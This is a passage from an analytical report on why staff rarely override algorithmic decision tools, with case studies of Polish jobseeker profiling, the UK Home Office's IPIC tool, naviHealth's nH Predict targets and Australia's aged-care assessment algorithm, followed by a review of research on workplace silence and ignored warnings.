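In the last row she never overrides, even when she is certain that the tool is wrong. Blame for wrong overrides cannot have that effect, because a worker who is certain she is right expects no blame. A compliance target or a very laborious form puts a burden on right overrides too, and a large enough burden will stop all of them. So if staff know that particular outputs are wrong and still accept them, targets, bans and paperwork are more likely causes than fear of making a mistake.

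The blame in this calculation is the penalty for a mistake multiplied by the chance that somebody discovers it. A penalty of 16 points with a 50% chance of discovery comes to 8 points. An agency could set identical penalties for both mistakes and still treat them unequally if its auditors review only overrides.

The harm to clients may be smaller than the drop in overrides suggests. Suppose the worker handles 100 cases and her values of *q* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.71 removes about 21 overrides. If her beliefs are accurate, about 13 would have corrected an error and about eight would have introduced one, so the office makes about five more mistakes.

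But her beliefs may be inaccurate. Green concludes that people mostly override algorithms badly, which suggests that many workers are too confident in their own judgement. If the tool is wrong only half the time when she puts the chance of an error at 71%, a threshold of 0.71 is about right for her clients. A manager could therefore discourage overrides for a bad reason and still improve decisions, but nobody would know without checking the outcomes.

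### When staff can make only a few overrides

The rule above treats each case separately, but in practice one override may use up something the worker needs for the next, such as a vacant housing place or her supervisor's patience. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a worker who can make at most K overrides over T periods.

In each period of the model, two households need one resource, and the default policy gives it to the needier household. The worker can override the default if the other household would benefit more. The gain from overriding, Δ, is zero when the needier household would also benefit more, and positive otherwise. Let V(τ, k) be the most welfare she can expect to produce with τ periods and k overrides left. Her best policy is to override when doing so would help and Δ is at least

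V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it for later. The threshold rises as her remaining overrides run down.

The simplest interesting case has two periods and one override (T = 2, K = 1). In the second period she has no reason to save the override, so she will use it for any positive gain. Saving it in the first period is therefore worth the average gain per period, counting periods without a gain as zero. Suppose overriding does no good half the time, and otherwise the gain is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The average is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so in the first period she should pass up a gain of 2 and use the override for a gain of 10. If the possible gains were 5 and 7, the average would still be 3, but she should use the override for either. Her chance of overriding in the first period is 25% in the first example and 50% in the second.

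Pokharel and colleagues prove a version of this result for a broad family of distributions. Multiplying every gain by 100 also multiplies the threshold by 100, so the worker overrides just as often. Her rate depends on the shape of the distribution. She should hold back if a few cases matter enormously and most matter little, but use her overrides early and routinely if the gains are all similar.

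In the model, a worker may leave a default alone even when she is certain it is wrong, because her overrides are limited and she expects a worse error next week. Pokharel and colleagues attribute the limit to scarce services, managers' oversight and staff time. The model does not include the purchase of a tool. If it were extended to include one, commitment to the tool would tighten the limit mainly through oversight, for instance if a manager began to question anyone who overrode the tool more than a few times a month.

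The researchers also compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer. The caseworkers used professional judgement without a scoring tool, so the researchers had to reconstruct a usual rule by training a decision tree on 34 household characteristics. They counted any placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override.

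Placements varied with the number of free places. When about four more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the usual rule were 19% lower. When about six more than usual (also one standard deviation) had left shelters, those odds were 16% higher. The odds of any override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal financial year begins.

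Pokharel and colleagues could not observe how much any household gained. They describe the result on free places as a consistency check, because it would also fit the simpler idea that discretion responds to scarcity. The Monday peak could arise because households that wait out the weekend arrive in worse shape, so more of them need an unusual placement. The data support the view that caseworkers depart from the usual rule more readily when the downsides are small, but they cannot show how staff treat a tool their employer has bought.

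### Profiling in Poland's job centres

Poland's employment offices used a points formula to sort jobseekers into three profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were reluctant to overrule it, even though they criticised it. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that a profile often barred people from particular kinds of help, and that the tool put about a third of jobseekers in the third profile and 65% in the second.

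Several factors in Sztandar-Sztanderska's four groups correspond to costs in the decision rule. At the policy level, she and Zieleńska point to ambiguous instructions and electronic surveillance. An adviser who does not know when a change is allowed, but knows that the system records it, has reason to expect blame. At the organisational level, they examine working conditions and how local managers interpreted the policy. Time pressure makes any extra step harder to take. They also found that advisers differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision and how they worked around the tool.

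The software may also have made overriding harder. Niklas describes mismatches between the law and the computer system, including in the rules for changing a profile, and says the rules made changes difficult in practice. Advisers could only do what the program allowed, however much discretion the law gave them.

Even under the same law and software, advisers behaved differently. According to Niklas, many treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment. A third group adjusted the profile to fit what the jobseeker expected. This variation suggests that national rules explain only part of the advisers' reluctance. It also suggests that making open overrides burdensome can lead advisers to hide their disagreement, since an adviser who can influence the answers on the form may get the profile she wants without recording an override.

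The link to a purchase is weak here, because the ministry built the tool and the offices that used it neither chose it nor paid for it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska class electronic surveillance as a policy-level factor, so the pressure may have come from the ministry, which had the most to lose if the tool failed. The commitment explanation predicts this. But a ministry that wanted jobseekers in Kraków and Gdańsk to be treated the same would also have watched for unusual numbers of changes. Job centres had also been trying to become more efficient since the 2007 financial crisis, which would have discouraged long deliberation over each profile with or without a costly new tool. Comparing the rules on overrides before and after the ministry began publicly defending the tool could help separate these explanations.

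### Accepting and rejecting in the Home Office's immigration tool

The UK Home Office's internal tool Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) recommends the next enforcement action in a case. It applies fixed rules to include or exclude records, then lists the results by priority. Officials can accept or reject each recommendation.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on internal documents that the campaign group obtained under freedom of information law. They indicate that rejecting a recommendation takes officials more work than accepting one, because only a rejection requires an explanation. Privacy International argues that officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases will be tempted to accept recommendations without examining them.

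The Home Office gave a different account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the department said it had no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and encouraged them to reject any that were inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation does not put it into effect, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system.

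These accounts are compatible. An official with no acceptance target still has to write the explanation, and a target for the number of cases completed would make that time harder to spare. But accepting also creates work, because accepted actions have to be entered in a second system. The difference in total effort between overriding and accepting may therefore be smaller than the difference on the IPIC screen, and accepting could even take more effort.

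Privacy International also objects that officials have longer to change their decision after rejecting a recommendation than after accepting one. It is unclear which choice this favours. An official who worries about rejecting wrongly might be more willing to override the tool if she knows she can still change her mind. But an official who accepts in haste has less time to correct the mistake, and the longer window after a rejection could also give managers more time to press officials to withdraw it.

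The ICO accepted the Home Office's explanation of the tool, but was deciding only whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. Privacy International has since asked the ICO to assess the processing itself. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) allege that IPIC and a second tool, which reviews the electronic tagging of people on immigration bail, contain "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. They also allege that the guidance for caseworkers is unclear and inconsistent.

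Nothing in these documents links the requirement for a written reason to a purchase. The Home Office told Privacy International that it had developed IPIC's rules internally, so there was no supplier's contract to defend, although staff who build a system can become attached to it too. The department said it wanted to save staff the time they spent searching for their next case. Scrutinising every recommendation would use up some of that time, so the business case may have favoured quick acceptance. A more ordinary explanation is that a rejection may reveal a fault in the rules, and the people who maintain them need to know why the official rejected the recommendation. They would learn more if officials also had to explain a sample of their acceptances.

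### naviHealth's targets

The clearest allegation that an employer punished staff for departing from a tool's output comes from American health insurance. The company naviHealth manages nursing-home and rehabilitation care for private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, an alternative to the government's own insurance for older and disabled people. Its nH Predict algorithm compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long the patient will need nursing-home care. UnitedHealth Group, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5bn.

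Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the medical news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed employees. Herman told Weissmann (2024), in *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, that naviHealth's performance goals for 2022 required staff to keep patients' time in nursing homes within 3% of the algorithm's prediction. In 2023 the margin fell to 1%. Amber Lynch, a case manager, told the reporters that naviHealth dismissed her partly for missing the 1% target and partly for late paperwork, which she blamed on a heavy caseload.

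The target applied to the total across a worker's patients, so extra days for one patient left fewer for the others. Another case manager had 27 patients in one week. If the algorithm had predicted 17 days for each, the total would have been 459 days, and a 1% margin would have allowed fewer than five extra days for the whole group. The 3% margin would have allowed nearly 14. To give one patient another week under the 1% margin, the case manager would have had to find another patient who could leave early, or miss the target.

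UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides who gets care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians can refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are typically nurses or therapists, can approve care but not deny it. They use the algorithm to plan for patients' discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether a stay should continue. On each date the coordinator either authorises more care or refers the case to a physician.

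Even if all of that is true, the alleged targets could still have affected patients. A coordinator who must keep stays within 1% of the prediction has a reason to schedule a review close to the predicted date and to refer a borderline case instead of approving it. The physician could then decide independently on a case that might otherwise never have reached a physician. The company's reply is a fuller answer to the claim that software denied care than to the claim that managers pressed staff to follow a prediction.

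The timing offers some support for a link with the purchase. Employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm had been a guide before UnitedHealth took over, with room for their own judgement, and that its use became much more rigid afterwards. But in one of the reporters' cases, a different insurer followed the prediction closely before the takeover. Their account, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, describes Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder who the algorithm predicted would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. In June 2019 the insurer stopped paying for her care on the 17th day, after a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate. A judge later called the decision "at best, speculative".

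Financial incentive is a strong rival explanation. An insurer saves money on every day of nursing-home care it does not have to cover, and naviHealth had offered from early on to share such savings with its customers. If UnitedHealth had been given naviHealth for free, it would have had the same financial reason to hold staff to short stays. Owning the company may simply have given it the power to set staff targets.

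UnitedHealth's plans became customers of naviHealth in July 2019, ten months before the takeover, so it is also hard to say which purchase matters. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation's finding that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That comparison cannot separate the effects of the contract, the algorithm and the later change of owner.

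Patients and the families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the case is ongoing. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate has also spread through the case. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces that figure to the share of denials that patients overturned on appeal. The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those patients probably had the strongest cases, so the figure cannot be the error rate for all patients.

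The court has not decided whether the company used nH Predict to deny care. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. It must also produce documents on the savings it expected from acquiring naviHealth. Both sets of documents bear directly on the commitment explanation. If executives justified the price with a forecast of shorter stays, and managers later derived the 1% target from that forecast, the records would connect the purchase to the pressure on staff. If the target came from routine cost control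 that began before the takeover, the purchase would explain much less.

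## How Australia's aged-care tool lost its human override

naviHealth's case managers could depart from the algorithm's prediction, though they allegedly risked their jobs by doing so. Australian aged-care assessors do not have that choice. Since 1 November 2025, the law has barred them from changing the level of ongoing home care that a government algorithm assigns to an older person, even when they believe it is wrong. The government decided on this before the tool went live, which makes the case a useful check on the idea that organisations suppress overrides to protect a failing purchase.

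The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) consists of a questionnaire and a fixed-rule algorithm that turns the answers into a funding level. The algorithm uses information about what the person can do, how far existing help meets their needs, and any "compounding factors" that make their situation harder than that of others with similar abilities. It then assigns them to a level of Support at Home (the new home-care programme), assigns them to the more basic Commonwealth Home Support Programme, or classes them as ineligible for ongoing help. A separate algorithm sets their priority for Support at Home.

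### From prototype to budget decision

Development of the tool began with prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small "living lab" trial, in which assessors used the tool on actors playing older people. According to The Medical Republic, Julia Atkinson, a health department official, told a Senate hearing that assessors in this trial could override the tool's result.

A much larger trial began in April 2023. Over three months, assessors completed 22,002 assessments of older people. The department wanted to use the data to design the classification system and estimate its cost, and it asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough. Taylor Fry's review is in *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law.

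Some of the trial data were sparse. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few people met the criteria for them. Assessors also seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department stressed their importance.

Taylor Fry mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It did not review the modelling. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine funding. Its scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker. It understood that the department would test the model substantially first, and that the results would help determine how much of the final say a person kept.

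The Medical Republic reports that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Greg Pugh, the official in charge of home support, told senators that the decision to use an algorithm came "through normal budget deliberate processes". When they asked who had decided to remove the override, he said only that the decision was "made by government". In these quoted answers, he links the use of an algorithm to the budget more clearly than he links the removal of the override.

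Critics say that nobody trialled the algorithm, and Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that this emerged at a Senate hearing. The department points to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both claims can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and an earlier version of the tool, when the algorithm had no effect on funding. The 2024–25 assessments could have served as the cautious first period that Taylor Fry had in mind, if the department compared the algorithm's levels with those that assessors would have chosen.

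### What assessors learned on the eve of launch

Assessors had expected the override that early guidance promised. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant, was in the working group behind the tool's design. HelloCare (2026) reports that she called the launched system a betrayal of the group's intentions.

On 31 October 2025, the day before launch, the department issued a revised manual and prepared talking points for calls to every assessment organisation. Officials were to ask how staff were feeling, then explain that assessors could override the IAT only to recommend short-term help, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in residential care. For ongoing home support, assessors had to accept the level the system produced. The manual told them not to move someone from level 3 of Support at Home to level 4, for example.

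Officials presented the change as a clarification based on legal guidance, because the Aged Care Rules 2025 set the criteria for each level and do not let anyone approve a different one. They also prepared for a question that began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm used data from over 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry had reviewed those data without considering whether they justified taking the decision away from people. Officials also confirmed that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people, though they could choose culturally appropriate tests.

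The override function stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for short-term and residential care. Anyone who used it had to give a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing planned to monitor overrides from 1 November. If any broke the guidance, it would raise them with the assessment organisation as part of managing its contract, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach". ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office about a possible audit, values these contracts at A$1.5bn over five years. An assessor who defied the rule could therefore cause trouble for her employer as well as for herself.

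### What an assessor still decides

At the Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of assessors was if they could not override the tool. Atkinson replied that they provide a "check and balance" by confirming that the information in the tool accurately describes the person.

An assessment can take up to three hours when someone's needs are complex, and about 24% take place by phone. The assessor asks the questions, decides which of 11 clinically validated tests to use, and records the answers. She can add free text to help her write a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use it. She then runs the algorithm. An assessment delegate, who makes the formal decision, can request a correction within 42 days if the assessment contained an error. Neither the assessor nor the delegate can change the funding level or the priority category simply because they disagree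 with it.

Assessors can still influence the result through the answers they enter. An assessor who is sure that a client needs more help could record the client's mobility as slightly worse than it is, much as the Polish advisers worked around their profiling tool. It is unclear whether this happens, and it would not show up as an override. If it is common, funding is less consistent than the tool's uniform rules suggest, because it depends partly on which assessors are willing to exaggerate a client's needs.

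The tool can also produce a wrong result when people answer honestly. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. If an assessor used three tests that were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only about 86% of assessments. This is not an estimate of the tool's error rate, because one wrong score might not change a person's level. More importantly, Open Forum reports that no studies show how well these integrated assessments predict the services people receive or how they fare.

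### The department's case

Pugh told the hearing that "the old system wasn't working". Assessors had so much discretion that people with similar clinical needs could get very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of home-care packages were at level 4, the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. He also cited A$4bn of unspent funds in the old programme as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

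The department adds that aged-care funding is limited, so giving one person more leaves less for others. It therefore applies one set of rules, so that people with similar needs receive the same funding everywhere. It promised to monitor, review and update the algorithm, and anyone unhappy with a decision has 28 days to request a review. The department argues that assessors still exercise clinical judgement, because the algorithm is "only as strong as the information entered into it".

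The argument about variation is strong because if two assessors would give the same person different levels, at least one is wrong, though some of the gap between jurisdictions may reflect real differences in need. Green's conclusion that people mostly override algorithms badly also supports the department's case. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because people may leave funds unspent when they cannot find a carer. A consistent rule can also underestimate the needs of the same kind of person every time. Liao reports that the IAT repeatedly underrated the urgency of motor neurone disease, in which people can deteriorate quickly.

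### Complaints and reviews

In the tool's first five months, the department received 989 requests for review, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a statement by opposition MP David Batt that cites officials' evidence to the Senate. It had received 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. The monthly rate rose from about 14 to nearly 200. A new Aged Care Act and a new programme started on the same day as the tool's new role, and either could have prompted requests, so the increase does not measure the algorithm's errors.

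The first results looked good for the department. At the hearing, held by early April 2026, Pugh said the department had registered about 800 requests and finalised 181, of which 24 (13%) led to a different decision. By early June it had finalised 606 of the 989 requests. Liao gives outcomes for 541 of the finalised requests.

| Outcome by early June 2026 | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
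| Department affirmed the decision | 92 | 15% |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 | 22% |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 | 35% |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 decisions that the department either affirmed or changed, it changed 59%. As with the UnitedHealth appeals, people who see a review through probably have stronger cases than most, so the overall error rate could be far lower. Reviewers may also have changed some decisions by correcting an answer and running the tool again, rather than by overruling the algorithm.

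The government has cited the low rate of reviews in the tool's defence. If assessors kept up the 2024–25 pace of roughly 200,000 assessments a year, they completed about 83,000 in those five months, and about 1.2% led to a review request. But a frail person may not manage to write to the department within 28 days. Assessors' disagreement with the tool would be a better signal, and officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged an outcome. By forbidding most overrides, the department had given up the simplest record of where its assessors thought the tool was wrong.

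Complaints also came from outside the formal process. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers gain when their clients have more funding, so these examples would need an independent check. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, whose members do not sell care, said the tool had drawn hundreds of complaints.

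### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an investigation into automated aged care assessments in mid-April 2026, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Assessors had no authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results.

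The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was for agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them, and give people a way to seek review. The second was for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The Ombudsman wrote that, without more transparency, the IAT was a "technological black box". A departmental official had argued in an email of 19 October 2025 that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". But the same official noted that the published rules left out the equations for the compounding factors, which experts would have needed to check the algorithm. The department published more information on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders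 could use it to reproduce people's results.

The investigation's criticism concerns how the department ran and explained the system, so it would apply even if the algorithm were usually right. The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. When the department cited its trials and consultations, the Ombudsman replied that they had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

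The Ombudsman recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

### The Senate vote and the government's concessions

By then the government had been under pressure in Parliament for months. On 9 February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). In March the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the tool was "doing a good job".

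The government made its first concession on 3 June, when it announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. It then added the escalation process for complex cases, in which assessors can change the system's inputs but the algorithm still determines the funding. It also began a rapid review of how the system sets priorities. SBS News mentions the review in a report on John Wilson, who died in late April, three weeks before his funding came through. Shortly before the Senate voted on restoring the override, the government promised human intervention in "outlier" cases.

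The Senate passed the bill on 2 July 2026, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The Greens had sponsored it with the opposition Coalition and Pocock. Aged Care Insite reports that the bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result that underestimates someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the assessor had used the tool, and let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 seek a backdated reassessment. The bill also needed to pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority. In late October, the Ombudsman still described the law as giving assessors no power to overturn the tool's results.

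The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Independent reviewers will also examine how the system sets funding levels and priority. The government plans to publish their report and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027.

An algorithm can work well for most people and badly for those with a rare, fast-moving illness, and a special pathway is then a sensible repair. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, instead took the concessions as an admission of failure, saying "Either the IAT works, or it doesn't". The harder problem is that the department can create such pathways only for groups it already knows the tool is failing. An assessor with an override could deal with a case that nobody had anticipated.

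### Cost control or escalation

Escalation does not explain the removal of the override well. When the government decided to remove it, the final algorithm had not yet set anyone's funding, so the government had little failure to ignore. Attachment to the original design does not explain the decision either, since the 2022 trial had included an override, and Henderson's reaction suggests that at least some designers expected more room for human judgement.

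Cost control fits the timing better. When assessors disagree with the algorithm, they will probably want to increase a client's help more often than reduce it. If, to use invented figures, they raised 5% of 100,000 classifications by a level worth an extra A$10,000 a year, annual spending would rise by A$50m. The department had also planned to use the 2023 trial data for budget costings, and costings based on the algorithm's levels become unreliable if assessors can change those levels. A finance ministry could object to overrides on those grounds even if the tool had cost nothing to build.

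The government probably also wanted consistency. The rule stops assessors from raising or lowering a level, and if the only aim had been to save money, the government could have let them lower levels.

The months after launch are a better test of escalation, because by then there was evidence of trouble. The government responded with one exception after another but kept the general ban. This resembles the partial fixes at EuroBank, which left the basic disagreement about the project unresolved. But a government trying to limit spending would also prefer narrow exceptions, since each costs less than a general override. And a government determined to avoid bad news would be unlikely to commission an independent review and promise to publish it, although the review delays the main decision until 2027.

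Self-justification is also an unlikely motive for Rae, who became minister in May 2025, about a year after that budget. Concern for reputation is more plausible, because he has since defended the tool in public.

Offering the government an override with a fixed budget could help separate these motives. Assessors could raise some people's levels until they had spent a set sum, which would limit the added cost. If money is the main obstacle, ministers should find this much easier to accept than the Senate's bill. If they still refused, the reason would more likely be consistency or attachment to the tool, and a pilot in one state could show whether overrides made assessments less consistent. The independent review may provide a second test. If it finds that the algorithm underestimates some people's needs, and the government neither fixes the algorithm nor lets assessors correct its results,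 cost control will remain a possible explanation but escalation will be much harder to dismiss.

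## Why staff stop reporting faults, and what happened to some who did

An aged-care assessor in Australia cannot change the algorithm's result, but she can still report that it is wrong. Such a report is a system-level challenge, and it might protect every later client. If buying a tool commits managers to it, staff are likely to raise fewer objections when a manager has a stake in the tool, and managers are likely to disregard more of the objections they hear. Research on dissent at work makes both predictions plausible, though hardly any of it concerns AI tools. Insiders' accounts are harder to interpret, because managers who ignored warnings often also had to deliver savings or feared legal claims.

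### How silence becomes a habit

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken asked why most of an organisation's staff can know about a problem while almost nobody tells the people in charge. They traced this silence to managers who fear negative feedback and tend to believe that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers keep decisions at the top and set up few ways for staff to report problems. Staff compare experiences and come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. A recruit can pick up that belief from colleagues without ever having raised a concern.

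Their paper set out a theory and had no data of its own. In a 2003 follow-up study, Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear of looking like a troublemaker or a complainer, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would change nothing. The sample was small, and one such occasion in a whole career doesn't amount to habitual silence. A caseworker who fears her manager might report a fault in a new AI tool anonymously, but anonymity won't help if she thinks the agency will never give up a tool it has just signed a five-year contract for.

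James Detert and Amy Edmondson examined the unspoken rules behind such decisions. They interviewed nearly 200 people at all levels of a large high-technology company, and about half said it did not feel safe to speak up, even though the company had an ombudsperson and a grievance procedure. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), they describe five rules that employees took for granted:

- criticising something the boss helped to create amounts to criticising the boss;
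- nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution;
- nobody should go over the boss's head;
- nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others;
- speaking up harms a career.

In later studies they turned the rules into questionnaire items, and people who believed them more strongly reported keeping quiet more often.

The first rule is the closest this research comes to the commitment explanation. Staff who follow it will hesitate to criticise a tool their manager chose if they assume she is attached to it, even when she would welcome the criticism. The second rule is a particular obstacle with AI tools because a caseworker may see the tool fail in six of her own cases but rarely has access to the data that would show whether it fails across the agency. Nobody seems to have tested whether staff apply the first rule more strictly to a tool the manager bought than to one she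 inherited. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking the same questions in both kinds of office.

### Bad news on software projects

In *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects* (2003), Jeff Smith and Mark Keil (the co-author of the EuroBank study) model a similar reluctance among people who know that a project is in trouble. The model's basic steps come from research on whistleblowing. An employee first has to recognise that something is wrong and decide that somebody ought to report it. She then has to see reporting it as her own responsibility, and finally to judge that doing so is worth the risk. In a benefits office with 40 users of the same tool, the step of taking responsibility may be the weakest, since each user can assume that one of the other 39 has already told the IT department.

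Smith, Keil and two colleagues tested part of this in a role-playing experiment in the United States and Singapore, also published in 2003. Participants were less willing to report bad news if the imagined organisation treated messengers badly, and also if their managers had no other way of learning the truth. The second result is awkward for an agency, because front-line staff are least likely to report a tool's errors to a manager who relies entirely on them to learn about those errors.

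Those participants only said what they would do. Andrew Snow, Keil and Linda Wallace (2007) surveyed project managers about status reports they had written. The managers said they had biased their reports 60% of the time, and had made a project look better than it was about twice as often as they had made it look worse. That would mean roughly 40% of all reports were too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic. It was these managers' job to report on progress, so a caseworker with no duty to report on the software might say even less.

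All this evidence comes from projects that were still being built. Someone who reports that such a project is late may be admitting her own failure. A caseworker who reports a faulty tool has less to hide because she did not build it, but her report may reach the executive only through people who helped introduce it.

### What happens to a warning on the way up

Suppose the benefits officer whose tool misreads irregular earnings tells her team leader. Four layers of management stand between her and the executive who could suspend the tool, and each passes on 60% of the concerns it receives. The share that reaches the executive is

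0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13,

or about 13%. If only half the staff who notice a fault say anything in the first place, the figure falls to about 6%. None of these managers need think of herself as suppressing anything, since each passes on more concerns than she drops.

Repeating a warning helps less when every report goes through the same managers. If ten officers in separate offices each report the fault through a different chain of managers, the chance that at least one report gets through is about 75%. If all ten work under the same four managers, and each manager decides only once whether the fault deserves attention, the chance is 13%, the same as for a single report.

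Some filtering is useful, because staff can be mistaken and an executive cannot read every complaint. It does harm when managers drop the embarrassing concerns. The wording can also change at each layer of management. "The tool gets irregular earnings wrong" might become "some officers find irregular earnings difficult", which sounds like a case for more training.

### When managers hear the warning and carry on

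Managers sometimes hear a warning, understand it and continue as before. Keil and Daniel Robey called this the deaf effect in 2001, when they wrote about auditors who had tried to stop troubled software projects.

Experiments have since tested whose warnings managers take seriously. Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson (2006) asked participants to play a manager who receives a warning about a project, and found that they took it more seriously when the messenger was credible. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur (2016) found that participants were more likely to act on an auditor's warning if they saw the auditor as a partner rather than an opponent. A caseworker is at a disadvantage in both respects if the supplier's data scientists disagree with her and her manager already thinks she dislikes change.

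Disregarding a complaint can also be sound reasoning. Take the manager from the earlier example, who thinks there is a 30% chance that a new tool is bad. Suppose that staff complain about 80% of bad tools but also about 60% of good ones, because any new system is irritating at first. After a complaint, the probability that the tool is bad is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 36%,

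which is hardly a reason to suspend it. Now suppose that someone brings an analysis of thousands of cases, and that such analyses appear for 40% of bad tools and only 5% of good ones. The probability rises to 0.12 ÷ 0.155, or about 77%. A manager who shrugs at the complaint may be perfectly sensible, but it is much harder to excuse one who shrugs at the analysis. The best evidence of a deaf effect therefore comes from cases in which somebody did bring data or a legal opinion.

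Commitment to a purchase is only one possible reason managers don't listen. In *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their own competence asked staff for fewer ideas. In an experiment, participants made to feel less competent as managers also thought worse of an employee who spoke up. A manager whose tool is failing might well feel less competent, which would link the research on dissent to the research on escalation. But an insecure manager would presumably dislike criticism of anything, including a tool someone else chose.

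### Whether loyal staff speak up

Organisational commitment is an employee's attachment to the employer, which is different from a manager's commitment to a failing tool. It might make staff more or less likely to stay silent. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). He argued that loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain. He also warned that the people who care most about quality may leave first, which deprives the organisation of its best critics.

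A worker with a faulty tool can also work around it without leaving or complaining, as some Polish advisers did with their profiling tool. The workaround helps the jobseeker at the desk, but managers learn nothing from it.

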